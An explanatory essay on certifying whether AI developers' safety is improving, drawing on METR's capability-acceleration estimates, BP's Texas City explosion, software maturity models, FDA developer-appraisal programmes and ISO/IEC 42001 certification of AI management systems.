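The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

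Suppose, as a guess for the sake of the arithmetic, that hazard grows in step with the length of cyber tasks, doubling every eight months. Hazard then grows 2.8-fold in a year, and a developer that cuts its safeguard failure rate by two-thirds each year reduces risk by only 6%. If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.4, hazard grows 4.3-fold a year and risk rises by 43%, even though the developer's safeguards improve at the same rate as before. If progress doubles in speed, again with the same safeguard improvement, hazard grows eightfold a year and risk rises to 2.7 times its previous level.

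The acceleration may also be self-reinforcing. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If so, a rate of safeguard improvement that is sufficient today may be too slow next year.

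AI could also speed up work on safeguards, in which case s might fall faster as H grows faster. Much would depend on how a company divides its resources between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between them, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A certifier of trajectories would want to know that split.

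Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also considered the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability uncertain, and the benchmarks are becoming less informative as models reach the top scores. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

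If the 40-fold rise in attack time had been a 40-fold fall in s, it would have more than offset even the eightfold growth in hazard above, and in half the time. So R may well have fallen for biological misuse of the best-protected systems. For weakly protected systems and less defended kinds of misuse, the evidence suggests that R has risen. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that, across the field, the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". This is a judgement rather than a calculation, since nobody appears to have published estimates of both H and s for the same developer.

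### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers starting up a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. BP's safety figures had been improving before the explosion, which was one of the worst American workplace disasters in twenty years.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel on the safety of its American refineries. BP set up and paid for the panel, which James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led and which reported in January 2007. According to the panel's statement, quoted by CBS News, BP had concentrated on personal safety before the explosion and had achieved "significant improvements in personal injury rates", but had not given the same emphasis to process safety.

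Personal safety covers accidents such as falls, burns and crushed fingers, which usually hurt one person at a time, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. A company can improve personal safety with better boots, handrails and training without fixing a worn-out valve or an unreliable gauge. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The US Department of Energy wrote in a safety advisory that relying on those rates had produced a "false sense of confidence".

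BP's injury figures were correct, but they measured a different risk. Consider an imaginary refinery where everyday accidents kill one worker every ten years on average, and where each year brings a 1-in-50 chance of an explosion that would kill 15. Expected deaths are 0.1 a year from everyday accidents and 0.3 from explosions. The managers then halve everyday accidents but neglect maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion. Total expected deaths rise from 0.4 to 0.65 a year. But each year has a 96% chance of passing without an explosion, in which case the accident statistics will show only the improvement.

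On the morning of the Texas City explosion, a certificate that BP's injury rates were improving would have been accurate, and so would a certificate that they had reached some good level. The explosion is therefore evidence against bad indicators in general more than against trajectories in particular. But people are less likely to question a bad indicator when it is improving. They may ask what a low injury rate leaves out, but a rate that falls year after year looks like proof that the company's methods are working.

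AI developers could make the same mistake with the failures that are easiest to count. A chatbot gives rude answers and clumsy refusals every day, so its developer can watch their number fall from one version to the next. The routes to a catastrophe may produce no incidents until the first serious one. AISI's results for biological misuse are closer to the right kind of indicator because they concern a severe harm directly, but they would be a poor guide to a developer's cyber risk.

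The Baker panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The panel wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years. The CSB's own investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), listed process safety metrics among its key issues, along with safety culture, regulatory oversight and human factors. The CSB called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety performance.

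The industry later wrote a voluntary standard for such indicators. It sorts them into four tiers, from serious accidents that have already happened to earlier signs that one is becoming likely. It also counts incidents involving contractors, who can make up to half of the workforce. In its evaluation of the standard, the CSB welcomed the four tiers but noted that only the first two were standardised as rates, such as incidents per hour worked. Companies could therefore compare their records of past accidents, but not the measures most likely to help them foresee the next one.

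## Maturity levels

BP tracked injuries when it needed to track the condition of its valves and gauges. A maturity model rates an organisation on how well it controls its own work rather than on its results, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. It is probably the closest thing in wide use to a certificate of improvement, because a company that moves from level 2 to level 4 has changed how it works, and a company at level 5 must keep changing.

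### The Capability Maturity Model

The best-known scale is the five-level Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The US Defense Department had trouble with software, much of which it bought from contractors, and wanted to judge before signing a contract which contractors could deliver. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department sponsors, began work on a framework and a questionnaire, which had become the CMM by 1991.

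Paulk, Curtis and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the model in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*. New methods and tools had repeatedly failed to deliver the promised gains, and developers were realising that their basic problem was that they could not manage the process of writing software. Many projects ran so late and so far over budget that better tools made little difference.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) extended the approach to systems engineering, again with the department's money. CMMI replaced the CMM in 2002. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, now owns it.

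The middle column below follows the short definitions that *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) gives for the original levels. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary AI developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

| Level | State of the process | Testing for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, initial | Ad hoc; teams don't use the same processes | Some teams test and others don't |
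| 2, repeatable | Consistent use, but limited training and documentation | Every team tests in much the same way, mostly out of habit |
| 3, defined | Defined standards and mandatory training | The company has a written method and trains its testers in it |
| 4, managed | Measurement of the process | The company counts the dangerous abilities that its tests find and those that come to light only after release |
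| 5, optimizing | Continuous improvement of the process | The company uses those counts to change its tests, then checks whether the change helped |

A team of appraisers assigns a level by reading documents, interviewing staff and looking at a sample of projects. It compares what it finds with that level's key process areas, such as managing changes to the software. Under the CMM, an organisation moved up when it carried out most of the next level's process areas.

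"Optimizing" means that the organisation uses measurements to find and fix weaknesses in its process, not that its product is as good as it can be. The organisation also helps decide what counts as better. The FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023), guidance from the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes CMMI as a route to disciplined processes for achieving "key business objectives", including quality. A developer could fit that description by spending years on shipping its models faster.

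Still, level 5 gives a better reason to expect further improvement than a good record does, because the appraisers have examined the mechanism that is supposed to produce that improvement. The mechanism can break down. The firm that Harter and colleagues studied rose from level 1 to level 3 over twelve years, fell to level 2 in the thirteenth, returned to level 3 a year later, and eventually reached level 5. ISO's management-system standards also require continual improvement, but without the levels.

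That climb was also slow. A hazard that doubled every year would grow more than 16,000-fold in fourteen years. An AI developer would have to climb much faster than the firm did. It could presumably save some time by copying practices that the firm had to work out for itself.

### A high level and a dangerous product

A maturity level doesn't measure how hazardous a developer's systems are. Suppose a level 5 developer builds a system that would cause 10,000 units of harm a year without safeguards. Its process is excellent, and its safeguards stop all but 0.5% of the harm, which leaves 50 units a year. A level 2 developer makes a program that suggests pet names and would cause 1 unit of harm a year without safeguards. The developer's haphazard checks miss 40% of that, which leaves 0.4 units a year.

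The level 5 developer has 50 units of remaining risk, and the level 2 developer has 0.4. The level 5 developer therefore poses 125 times as much risk, despite its much better process. It would have to stop 99.996% of the harm to match the level 2 developer.

If both developers built the same system, a customer would have good reason to prefer the one at level 5, because the hazard would be the same and a mature process should lower the safeguard failure rate. The level is useful for comparing developers of similar products, but a regulator can't determine from it whether anyone should release the product.

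Even the link between maturity and the failure rate is an assumption, because a developer can have a well-documented, carefully measured process for testing the wrong thing. Software engineers have collected some evidence on whether higher maturity levels go with fewer serious failures.

### Maturity and defects

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. It found that products developed at higher maturity were better but also took more development effort. Better quality then saved time and effort because there was less to fix, and these savings outweighed the extra effort.

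A company could improve its software's overall quality without making it safer, for example by removing hundreds of spelling mistakes but leaving the fault that crashes the system. Hewlett-Packard had a somewhat similar experience when it set out to cut both its overall defect density and its number of serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, overall defect density had fallen sixfold, but the number of serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold.

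Harter and colleagues therefore looked at severity in their 2011 study. Their data cover twenty years of work on a system of 7.7 million lines of code that a customer used to manage its inventory. During that time the developer went from level 1 to level 5. The data include 6,190 defects that testers found during development and 1,355 that users found later. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or made an important function fail. The data are unusually good because the developer and the customer checked each other's classifications.

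They then estimated the chance that a defect, once found, would be severe. The table gives their estimates for different types of project.

| Type of project | Severe share in development, level 1 → level 5 | Severe share among users, level 1 → level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% → 53% | 80% → 26% |
| More complex | 66% → 45% | 83% → 17% |
| Less complex | 61% → 60% | 77% → 37% |
| Larger | 69% → 44% | 81% → 20% |
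| Smaller | 58% → 61% | 79% → 33% |
| Clearer requirements | 64% → 47% | 78% → 24% |
| Vaguer requirements | 63% → 59% | 82% → 29% |

The fall from 80% to 26% is large, and it concerns the defects that matter most, those that reached users. Maturity also seems to have helped most on large and complex projects. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the idea to AI.

The results for vague requirements are less so. During development, maturity made little difference when nobody had said clearly what the software should do. AI developers are often in that position, because no one can write a full specification of how a chatbot should behave. (Among defects that users found, vagueness made no significant difference to the benefit.)

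One weakness of the measure is that the share of severe defects can fall even if their number does not. If users first find 80 severe defects and 20 minor ones, and later find 80 severe and 228 minor, the severe share drops from 80% to 26%. This is probably not what happened, since earlier research had found that total defects fall as maturity rises. But the percentages alone don't rule it out, and they don't cover defects that nobody has found.

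The result for development defects is also fragile. The raw correlation between maturity and severity was almost zero (−0.009). Maturity was statistically significant only in a model where its effect could vary with size, complexity and clarity, and only modestly (p = 0.032, on a one-tailed test). The result for defects that users found is much stronger.

### What a few firms can show

Although the study covers 7,545 defects, it follows only one firm, which climbed the maturity scale once. Anything else that improved over those twenty years, such as the programmers' tools or their knowledge of the system, would have improved alongside the maturity level. Harter and colleagues checked several other possible explanations, including team size, experience and turnover, and none had a significant effect. They didn't include the calendar year in the model, so a general improvement over time could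 account for part of the result.

Studying one firm helped because its hiring policies, management structure and development methods stayed much the same. Harter and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not apply to other organisations, though they expect the broad results to apply.

Other studies add less evidence than one would expect from their number. Harter and Slaughter used twelve years of data from the systems integration division of an IT company. The 2011 data came from the same kind of division at a large IT corporation, so this may well be the same firm. Agrawal and Chari examined 37 projects from four organisations and found that most factors thought to affect effort, quality and development time mattered less than earlier research had suggested. But all 37 projects were at level 5, so the sample has no projects at lower levels for comparison.

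Studies like these can show that serious failures sometimes become less common as a company's maturity level rises, perhaps because of the rise. Firms that keep twenty years of audited defect records and let researchers read them are unlikely to be typical, so these studies can't show how often failures fall in this way, particularly among companies that seek a higher level mainly because a customer demands it.

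### The critics

Some software engineers distrusted the levels from the start. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (1991), Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan objected that government evaluators turned contractors' yes-or-no answers into a single grade, since a few answers could move a company up or down a level and might decide who won a contract. Watts Humphrey, who had led the work on the framework, replied with Bill Curtis that the questionnaire was a starting point for an investigation and that evaluators were supposed to look at the evidence behind the answers. This is a fair defence of a careful evaluation, but it is less help to someone who sees only the final grade.

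James Bach, a software tester, went further in *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994). He argued that the model had no real theory and little evidence behind it, that it focused on processes at the expense of people, and that companies would pursue the level instead of better software. He pointed out that some of the most successful software companies of the time would have scored level 1.

Defenders answered that a level 1 company can do excellent work, but that its success depends on particular people and may end when they leave. Curtis also helped to write a separate maturity model for managing staff. The 2011 study is some evidence against Bach's view too, since maturity predicted severity and team experience did not. But all the teams worked for one company, which presumably hired people of broadly similar ability, so the study is a weak test of whether talent matters more than process.

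Bach's worry about companies pursuing the level for its own sake seems to be the strongest of these objections. The defect studies don't address it, because they didn't cover companies that had done this. The worry applies more strongly to a certificate, which gives companies a commercial reason to do so.

### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

The FDA has tried to use organisational assessments in regulation. It normally reviews medical devices individually, under a 1976 legal framework that suits software poorly because developers may want to update a program many times a year. In July 2017 it launched a pilot to test whether it could assess the developer instead and then review each product more lightly. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports the results.

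Under the plan, an "excellence appraisal" would examine whether a company had a strong culture of quality, a shorter review would cover the individual product, and the company would then monitor how the product performed in use. To test this, FDA staff went back over old applications and planned to prepare mock applications in the new format, which they would compare with ordinary reviews of the same devices. The ordinary review always decided whether a company could sell the device, so the test did not affect which devices reached patients.

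Only nine companies took part. US law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more people or firms. The FDA also limited formal tests to the route to market for new types of device with low or moderate risk, which left few devices to test.

In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from performance indicators, such as figures on complaints, defects and security, than from written procedures alone. It collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories. It also found that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented processes, some could show that they used indicators to support safety, and the most mature could name specific occasions when an indicator had led them to change a process or a device.

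Passing this knowledge on to product reviewers was harder. They could use a short statement that a company had passed, if they didn't have to investigate further, or a detailed report to study alongside the device. A summary in between raised more questions than it answered. The early appraisals had also begun without fixed criteria, and their findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

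The FDA concluded that appraising a developer did not justify dropping separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity across all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. The agency was not yet able to identify even a set of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA decided that the approach was impractical under its existing legal powers and that a new system would need legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, mentions an expert who felt vindicated because he had warned about the legal problem early on. But a new law alone wouldn't have made an appraisal of a company evidence that its latest device worked.

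### The Voluntary Improvement Program

A second FDA programme, the Voluntary Improvement Program, relies less on the appraisal and has lasted longer. It began as a pilot in 2018 and uses a version of CMMI adapted for medical devices. A factory or other site pays for an appraisal every year, and the first covers 11 practice areas. The site then draws up an improvement plan, meets its lead appraiser every quarter and submits performance figures of its choice.

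The FDA's 2023 guidance says that the programme "does not issue a rating or a certification". The appraisers don't check whether the site obeys the law, and the FDA sees only summary scores and the performance figures. In return for taking part, a site can leave some material out of certain applications, and the FDA aims to review some manufacturing changes in 10 days instead of 30 and changes of manufacturing site in 25 days instead of up to 180. According to the FDA's *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024), a webinar for manufacturers, newly enrolled sites also get a two-year break from routine inspections.

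A site normally needs a good compliance history to join the programme. A site without one can be admitted, but it may not receive some benefits until the FDA has verified that it complies with the law. The agency can still inspect any site and remove it from the programme. The FDA therefore rewards improvement only on top of a minimum standard that it checks separately, which is much safer than using a maturity model to certify improvement alone. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification started with maturity requirements but later dropped them.

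About 120 sites had enrolled when the FDA assessed the programme in 2024. In a preliminary comparison, recalls, including those in the most serious class, appeared to be falling faster at enrolled sites than elsewhere. If this result holds up, it bears more directly on safety than the defect studies do, because a recall is a response to a problem with a real product.

Other explanations are possible. Sites volunteer, pay for the appraisal and have mostly passed an inspection already, so they probably differ from other sites in ways that also affect recalls. The break from inspections could also reduce recalls, since inspections can find faults that lead to them. A fairer test would compare sites that joined with similar sites that applied and had to wait. Even that would provide little evidence about a new and more dangerous device, because recalls reflect products already on the market.

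The other evidence mostly concerns satisfaction. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports a 2024 survey of 362 respondents, of whom 95% said the appraisal had identified ways to improve product quality and 83% said it had added value. The programme runs through the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership. Its page for recruiting sites, *Continuously Enhancing Patient Safety is Everyone’s Responsibility*, lists more striking gains, such as a 95% reduction in complaints per million, but doesn't say how many sites achieved this.

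One manager said at Craven's conference that her company had kept the same lead appraiser for six years, which helped the appraiser understand the business. Such familiarity is useful in a coach but would be a problem in a certifier, because an appraiser who has advised a company for years is partly grading her own advice. The FDA said in 2024 that no appraisal had yet raised an issue that threatened a site's place in the programme. That may mean the entry requirements work, or that appraisers rarely report serious problems to the FDA.

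The programme's popularity has also increased average review times. Enrolled sites' share of all 30-day notices, the applications for manufacturing changes, rose from under 1% to about 38%, and the FDA was missing its target more often than it wanted. In April 2025, officials still called the programme a priority and hoped to expand it.

### Maturity models for AI developers

Researchers have applied the idea to AI. In 2024, for example, Ravit Dotan and colleagues proposed a maturity model based on the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Such a model can help a company find gaps in its own practices. Using it to certify a developer would require evidence that higher levels are associated with less harm, or at least with safeguards that are harder to break.

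That evidence will be hard to get. Suppose a researcher appraised the six companies that signed the White House accord, rated three at a high maturity level and three at a low one, and found that all three high-level companies had better safeguards than all three low-level ones. Even this result, the clearest possible, would occur by chance one time in 20 if maturity had nothing to do with safeguards. The researcher would also have to allow for differences in hazard, since the companies build different systems and sell them to different users.

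Until someone has better data, the FDA's test for its most mature companies is probably the most useful one to borrow, because companies must give an example. An AI developer could claim the top level only if it could name a release it had delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a safety measurement, and show the appraiser the records. This would be harder to fake than a written procedure, though a developer could still pick a release it didn't much mind delaying.

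## Continual improvement in ISO management systems

Conformity with an ISO management-system standard is pass or fail, and an organisation must keep improving to pass. Companies hold certificates under these standards for quality, environmental management, information security and, since the end of 2023, AI. The requirement is to improve the management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation runs one aspect of its work, so it only resembles certifying a trajectory.

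### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO gives these standards the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so clause 10 covers improvement whether the standard is about pollution or AI. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements start at clause 4. The table summarises the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition of that standard.

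| Clause | What an AI developer must do |
|---|---|
| 4, context | Work out who has a stake in its AI systems and decide what the management system will cover |
| 5, leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6, planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives |
| 7, support | Provide money, competent staff and records |
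| 8, operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risk at planned intervals or when something significant changes |
| 9, performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
| 10, improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the management system |

The clauses follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015), an edition of ISO 14001, describes the four steps. An organisation sets objectives and designs processes to reach them, runs the processes, measures the results against its policy and objectives, and acts on what it finds before repeating the cycle.

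Much of the "act" step concerns nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own rules. Suppose a developer requires a misuse assessment before every release, and its internal auditor finds a model that was released without one. The developer must do the missing assessment and deal with any consequences. It must also find out why the release team skipped the assessment, check whether the same thing happened with other models, remove the cause if necessary, and later review whether the remedy worked. ISO calls removing the cause "corrective action", to distinguish it from fixing the one case.

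This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but a nonconformity isn't the same as a danger. If the developer had done the assessment, found a serious risk and released the model anyway with the right signatures, the auditor might have had nothing to report.

### What has to improve

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its management system. Roughly, a suitable system fits the organisation and its circumstances, and an adequate one covers everything it needs to. Of the three terms, the standard defines only effectiveness, as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results.

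Under that definition, effectiveness depends on what the developer planned. A developer that planned to investigate serious incidents within 90 days, and always does, is fully effective on this point even if 90 days is far too slow. A developer that planned to take five days and usually takes seven is less effective, although the people exposed to its systems would probably prefer its faster investigations.

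ISO 14001 connects improvement to results a little more firmly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A note to its definition of continual improvement relates the term to using the management system to enhance environmental performance. Another note adds that improvement need not happen in all areas at once or without interruption. The definition in ISO/IEC 42001 has neither note and covers performance in general, which can mean the results of using AI systems or of the management system itself, depending on context.

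Even the environmental standard contains no specific performance criteria. ISO warns in the standard's introduction that adopting it won't guarantee the best environmental outcomes, and that two organisations with similar activities can both conform despite having different legal obligations, technologies and environmental performance goals. For example, one paint factory might aim to release no more than 10 tonnes of solvent a year and another no more than 100. If the law allows both figures, both factories can hold the certificate. If the second factory cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 90 while the first stayed at 10, the second would have the better record of improvement but still release nine times as much solvent.

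ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer's top managers to consider trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results when they review its AI management system. A certifier of trajectories would want this information, but the standard neither requires the developer to publish it nor sets a rate at which the trends must improve.

### Earning a certificate and keeping it

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body audits a new applicant in two stages. In the first, auditors read the applicant's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows its procedures and whether its management system works. Someone who wasn't on the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate.

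Auditors grade the nonconformities they find as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and the applicant must fix it before certification. For a minor one, the certifier can accept a plan to fix it, so a newly certified organisation may still have unresolved minor nonconformities.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* describes this cycle for the company's own AI certificate, with a smaller "surveillance" audit every year and a renewal audit at the end. In surveillance audits, the certifier looks at internal audits, management reviews, action on earlier nonconformities and progress with planned improvements. Because the organisation writes the improvement plans itself, an auditor can confirm that it is carrying them out without judging whether they are adequate.

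Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that auditors had no findings on Amazon's cloud business in November 2025, a year after certification. Microsoft's Copilot had its second clean audit in a row, with no nonconformities and no "improvement observations", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. These are good results, but they may mean only that the auditors had nothing to suggest. A customer can't tell from them how much the management system improved during the year, let alone whether the product became safer.

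An organisation doesn't need a history of improvement to get its first certificate, either. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a newly formed company may be able to qualify before it is fully operational, if it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance in place. Such a company has no trajectory yet, so its certificate would attest that it has a mechanism for improving, much as a level 5 appraisal does, but with less evidence that the mechanism has worked.

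Certifiers limit what they promise. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere states that it does not imply that the company's products, processes or services are certified. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026), which covers Google Cloud's quality management under ISO 9001, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because auditors look only at samples. Customers who see only a badge on a website are unlikely to read either disclaimer.

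### Choosing one's own criteria

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer makes several choices that largely determine what its certificate means, starting with the scope of the management system. The AIQI Consortium notes that the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. A developer could therefore certify the department that runs its public chatbot and leave out the one that trains its models.

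The developer then sets its own criteria, which must separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, because the standard doesn't fix the dividing line. It assesses each risk's likelihood, where applicable, and its consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compares the result with those criteria. The standard uses ISO's broad definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers good and bad effects and can include a threat to the developer's own plans.

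The developer must conduct a separate impact assessment of what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. This is one of the standard's better features, since a company that considered only its own losses might overlook harm to other people. But the developer doesn't have to disclose the results or withhold the system if they are bad.

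To deal with the risks, the developer selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It compares its selection with the 38 reference controls in Annex A, which include a process for reporting concerns, an assessment of impacts on society and a plan for telling users about incidents. Twenty-five of the 38 require the developer to document something, and none limits how a system may behave. The control on verification and validation requires the developer to define its tests and specify criteria for using them, but lets the developer choose both. Another requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before deployment, but does not list them.

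The developer doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. It can also add its own controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a valuable framework and checklist that "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Some risk will remain, and designated managers must approve its acceptance. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's products. StackAware accepted one risk it considered marginal, relied on OpenAI's indemnity to transfer some of the risk of copyright lawsuits, and reduced another risk by opting out of model training wherever it could. Accepting a risk is thus an ordinary outcome of the process, which seems reasonable for a company worried about its own data. An AI developer, however, can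 accept risks to people who have no say in the decision.

This freedom has limits, because the developer must commit to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones, and must check whether its controls work. If it planned for a filter to stop 90% of harmful requests and the filter stops only 60%, it has to review its treatment of that risk. A good auditor would also object to criteria under which every risk was acceptable, since they wouldn't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The records also name the people who accepted a risk, which may make them more careful about accepting it.

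These choices suit a standard meant for any organisation of any size, because a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a laboratory that trains the most capable models could hardly share one numerical limit. However, customers can't compare the two certificates without reading the scope, the criteria and the accepted risks behind each, and some of those documents are usually confidential.

### A developer that conforms and accepts a high risk

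A hypothetical developer sells access to a model and worries that customers will use it for cyberattacks. It estimates that the model would cause 400 units of harm a year without safeguards. Its safeguards stop 90% of that harm, leaving 40 units a year. Independent experts would set the acceptable limit at 15.

Under the developer's own criteria, any risk up to 50 is acceptable if the chief executive approves it. She reads the assessment, including a frank section on what an attack could do to hospitals, and signs it. The company adopts all 38 controls, trains its staff and keeps flawless records. It also sets an objective of finishing its risk assessments on time. It finishes 70% of them on time in the first year and 95% in the second.

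| Year | Hazard | Safeguard failure rate | Remaining risk | Company's limit | Experts' limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | 800 | 6% | 48 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 4% | 64 | 50 | 15 |

By the second year, the management system is more effective and the safeguards are better, but the risk has risen by a fifth, to 48 units. An auditor would have grounds for a nonconformity if the company had skipped an assessment or forgotten the signature. She would have much weaker grounds for one over the level of risk, because the company has compared it with its criteria and followed its procedure. If she asked where the figure of 50 came from, the company could answer that it had weighed the danger against the product's benefits.

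In the third year the risk exceeds the company's own limit, so the company has to respond. It could strengthen its safeguards or restrict the product. It could also raise its limit to 70, if it plans and documents the change. ISO requires the company to maintain its criteria, which includes updating them, but doesn't require each version to be at least as strict as the last.

A real developer might set a much lower limit and keep to it, and its certificate would look the same. This arrangement lacks a minimum level of safety that the developer cannot change.

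### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Several leading developers have their AI management systems certified. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, which the American national accreditation board had accredited, issued it. Anthropic presented the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, but the announcement did not list the products or models covered. Anthropic also includes the standard among its credentials on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the standard.

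OpenAI describes a wider scope. On its *Security & privacy* page, it displays a certification badge and says that its AI management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as producer and provider of AI. OpenAI's product-by-product list, *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, has columns for security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't mention the standard either, most likely because both pages are about data protection. A customer would still need to see the certificate to find out which models it covers.

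The large cloud companies mostly name products when describing their ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Google lists its Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Microsoft has also announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The certificate Amazon announced in November 2024 covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite family of models.

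Product names are useful to a company choosing office software, but they provide little information about models that a developer uses only internally, or about how well it protects the weights of its next model. Some of the certified management systems may cover these matters, but assuming so would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn of.

### Standards for the certifiers

Several of these companies got their first certificates before July 2025, when ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its specific rules for certifiers of AI management systems. These add to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, ISO/IEC 42006 mainly covers auditor competence, the calculation of audit time and the contents of certification documents.

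An auditor who has only checked factories may not know what to ask about a training run, and a certifier competing on price has a reason to offer a short audit. The AIQI Consortium notes that the time an audit needs varies with the size, complexity and maturity of the management system. A common method for calculating audit time makes it harder for applicants to shop around for the quickest certifier.

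Better auditors will find more gaps between a developer's rules and its practice. But ISO/IEC 42006 governs how certifiers work, and the standard they apply is still ISO/IEC 42001. In the example above, a competent auditor would understand the risk of 48 better than a poor one, but would still have to compare it with the company's limit of 50.

### Why the EU wants a different standard

The European Union's AI Act regulates certain AI systems much as older laws regulate lifts or medical devices. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market, such as one that ranks job applicants, must meet requirements for that system, and Article 17 requires it to run a quality management system to ensure that it does. The AIQI Consortium explains that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers organisational practices, whereas the Act covers individual AI systems and emphasises product safety throughout their life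 cycle.

The Act and ISO also define risk differently. In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the harms are to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can't offset these harms against a commercial opportunity the way ISO's definition, the "effect of uncertainty", would allow.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, therefore began writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for quality management under the Act. It links the management system to the Act's requirements for each product, including testing, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also covers the provider's duties after sale to monitor the system and report serious incidents. A provider whose management system works well would still not comply if its product didn't meet the requirements.

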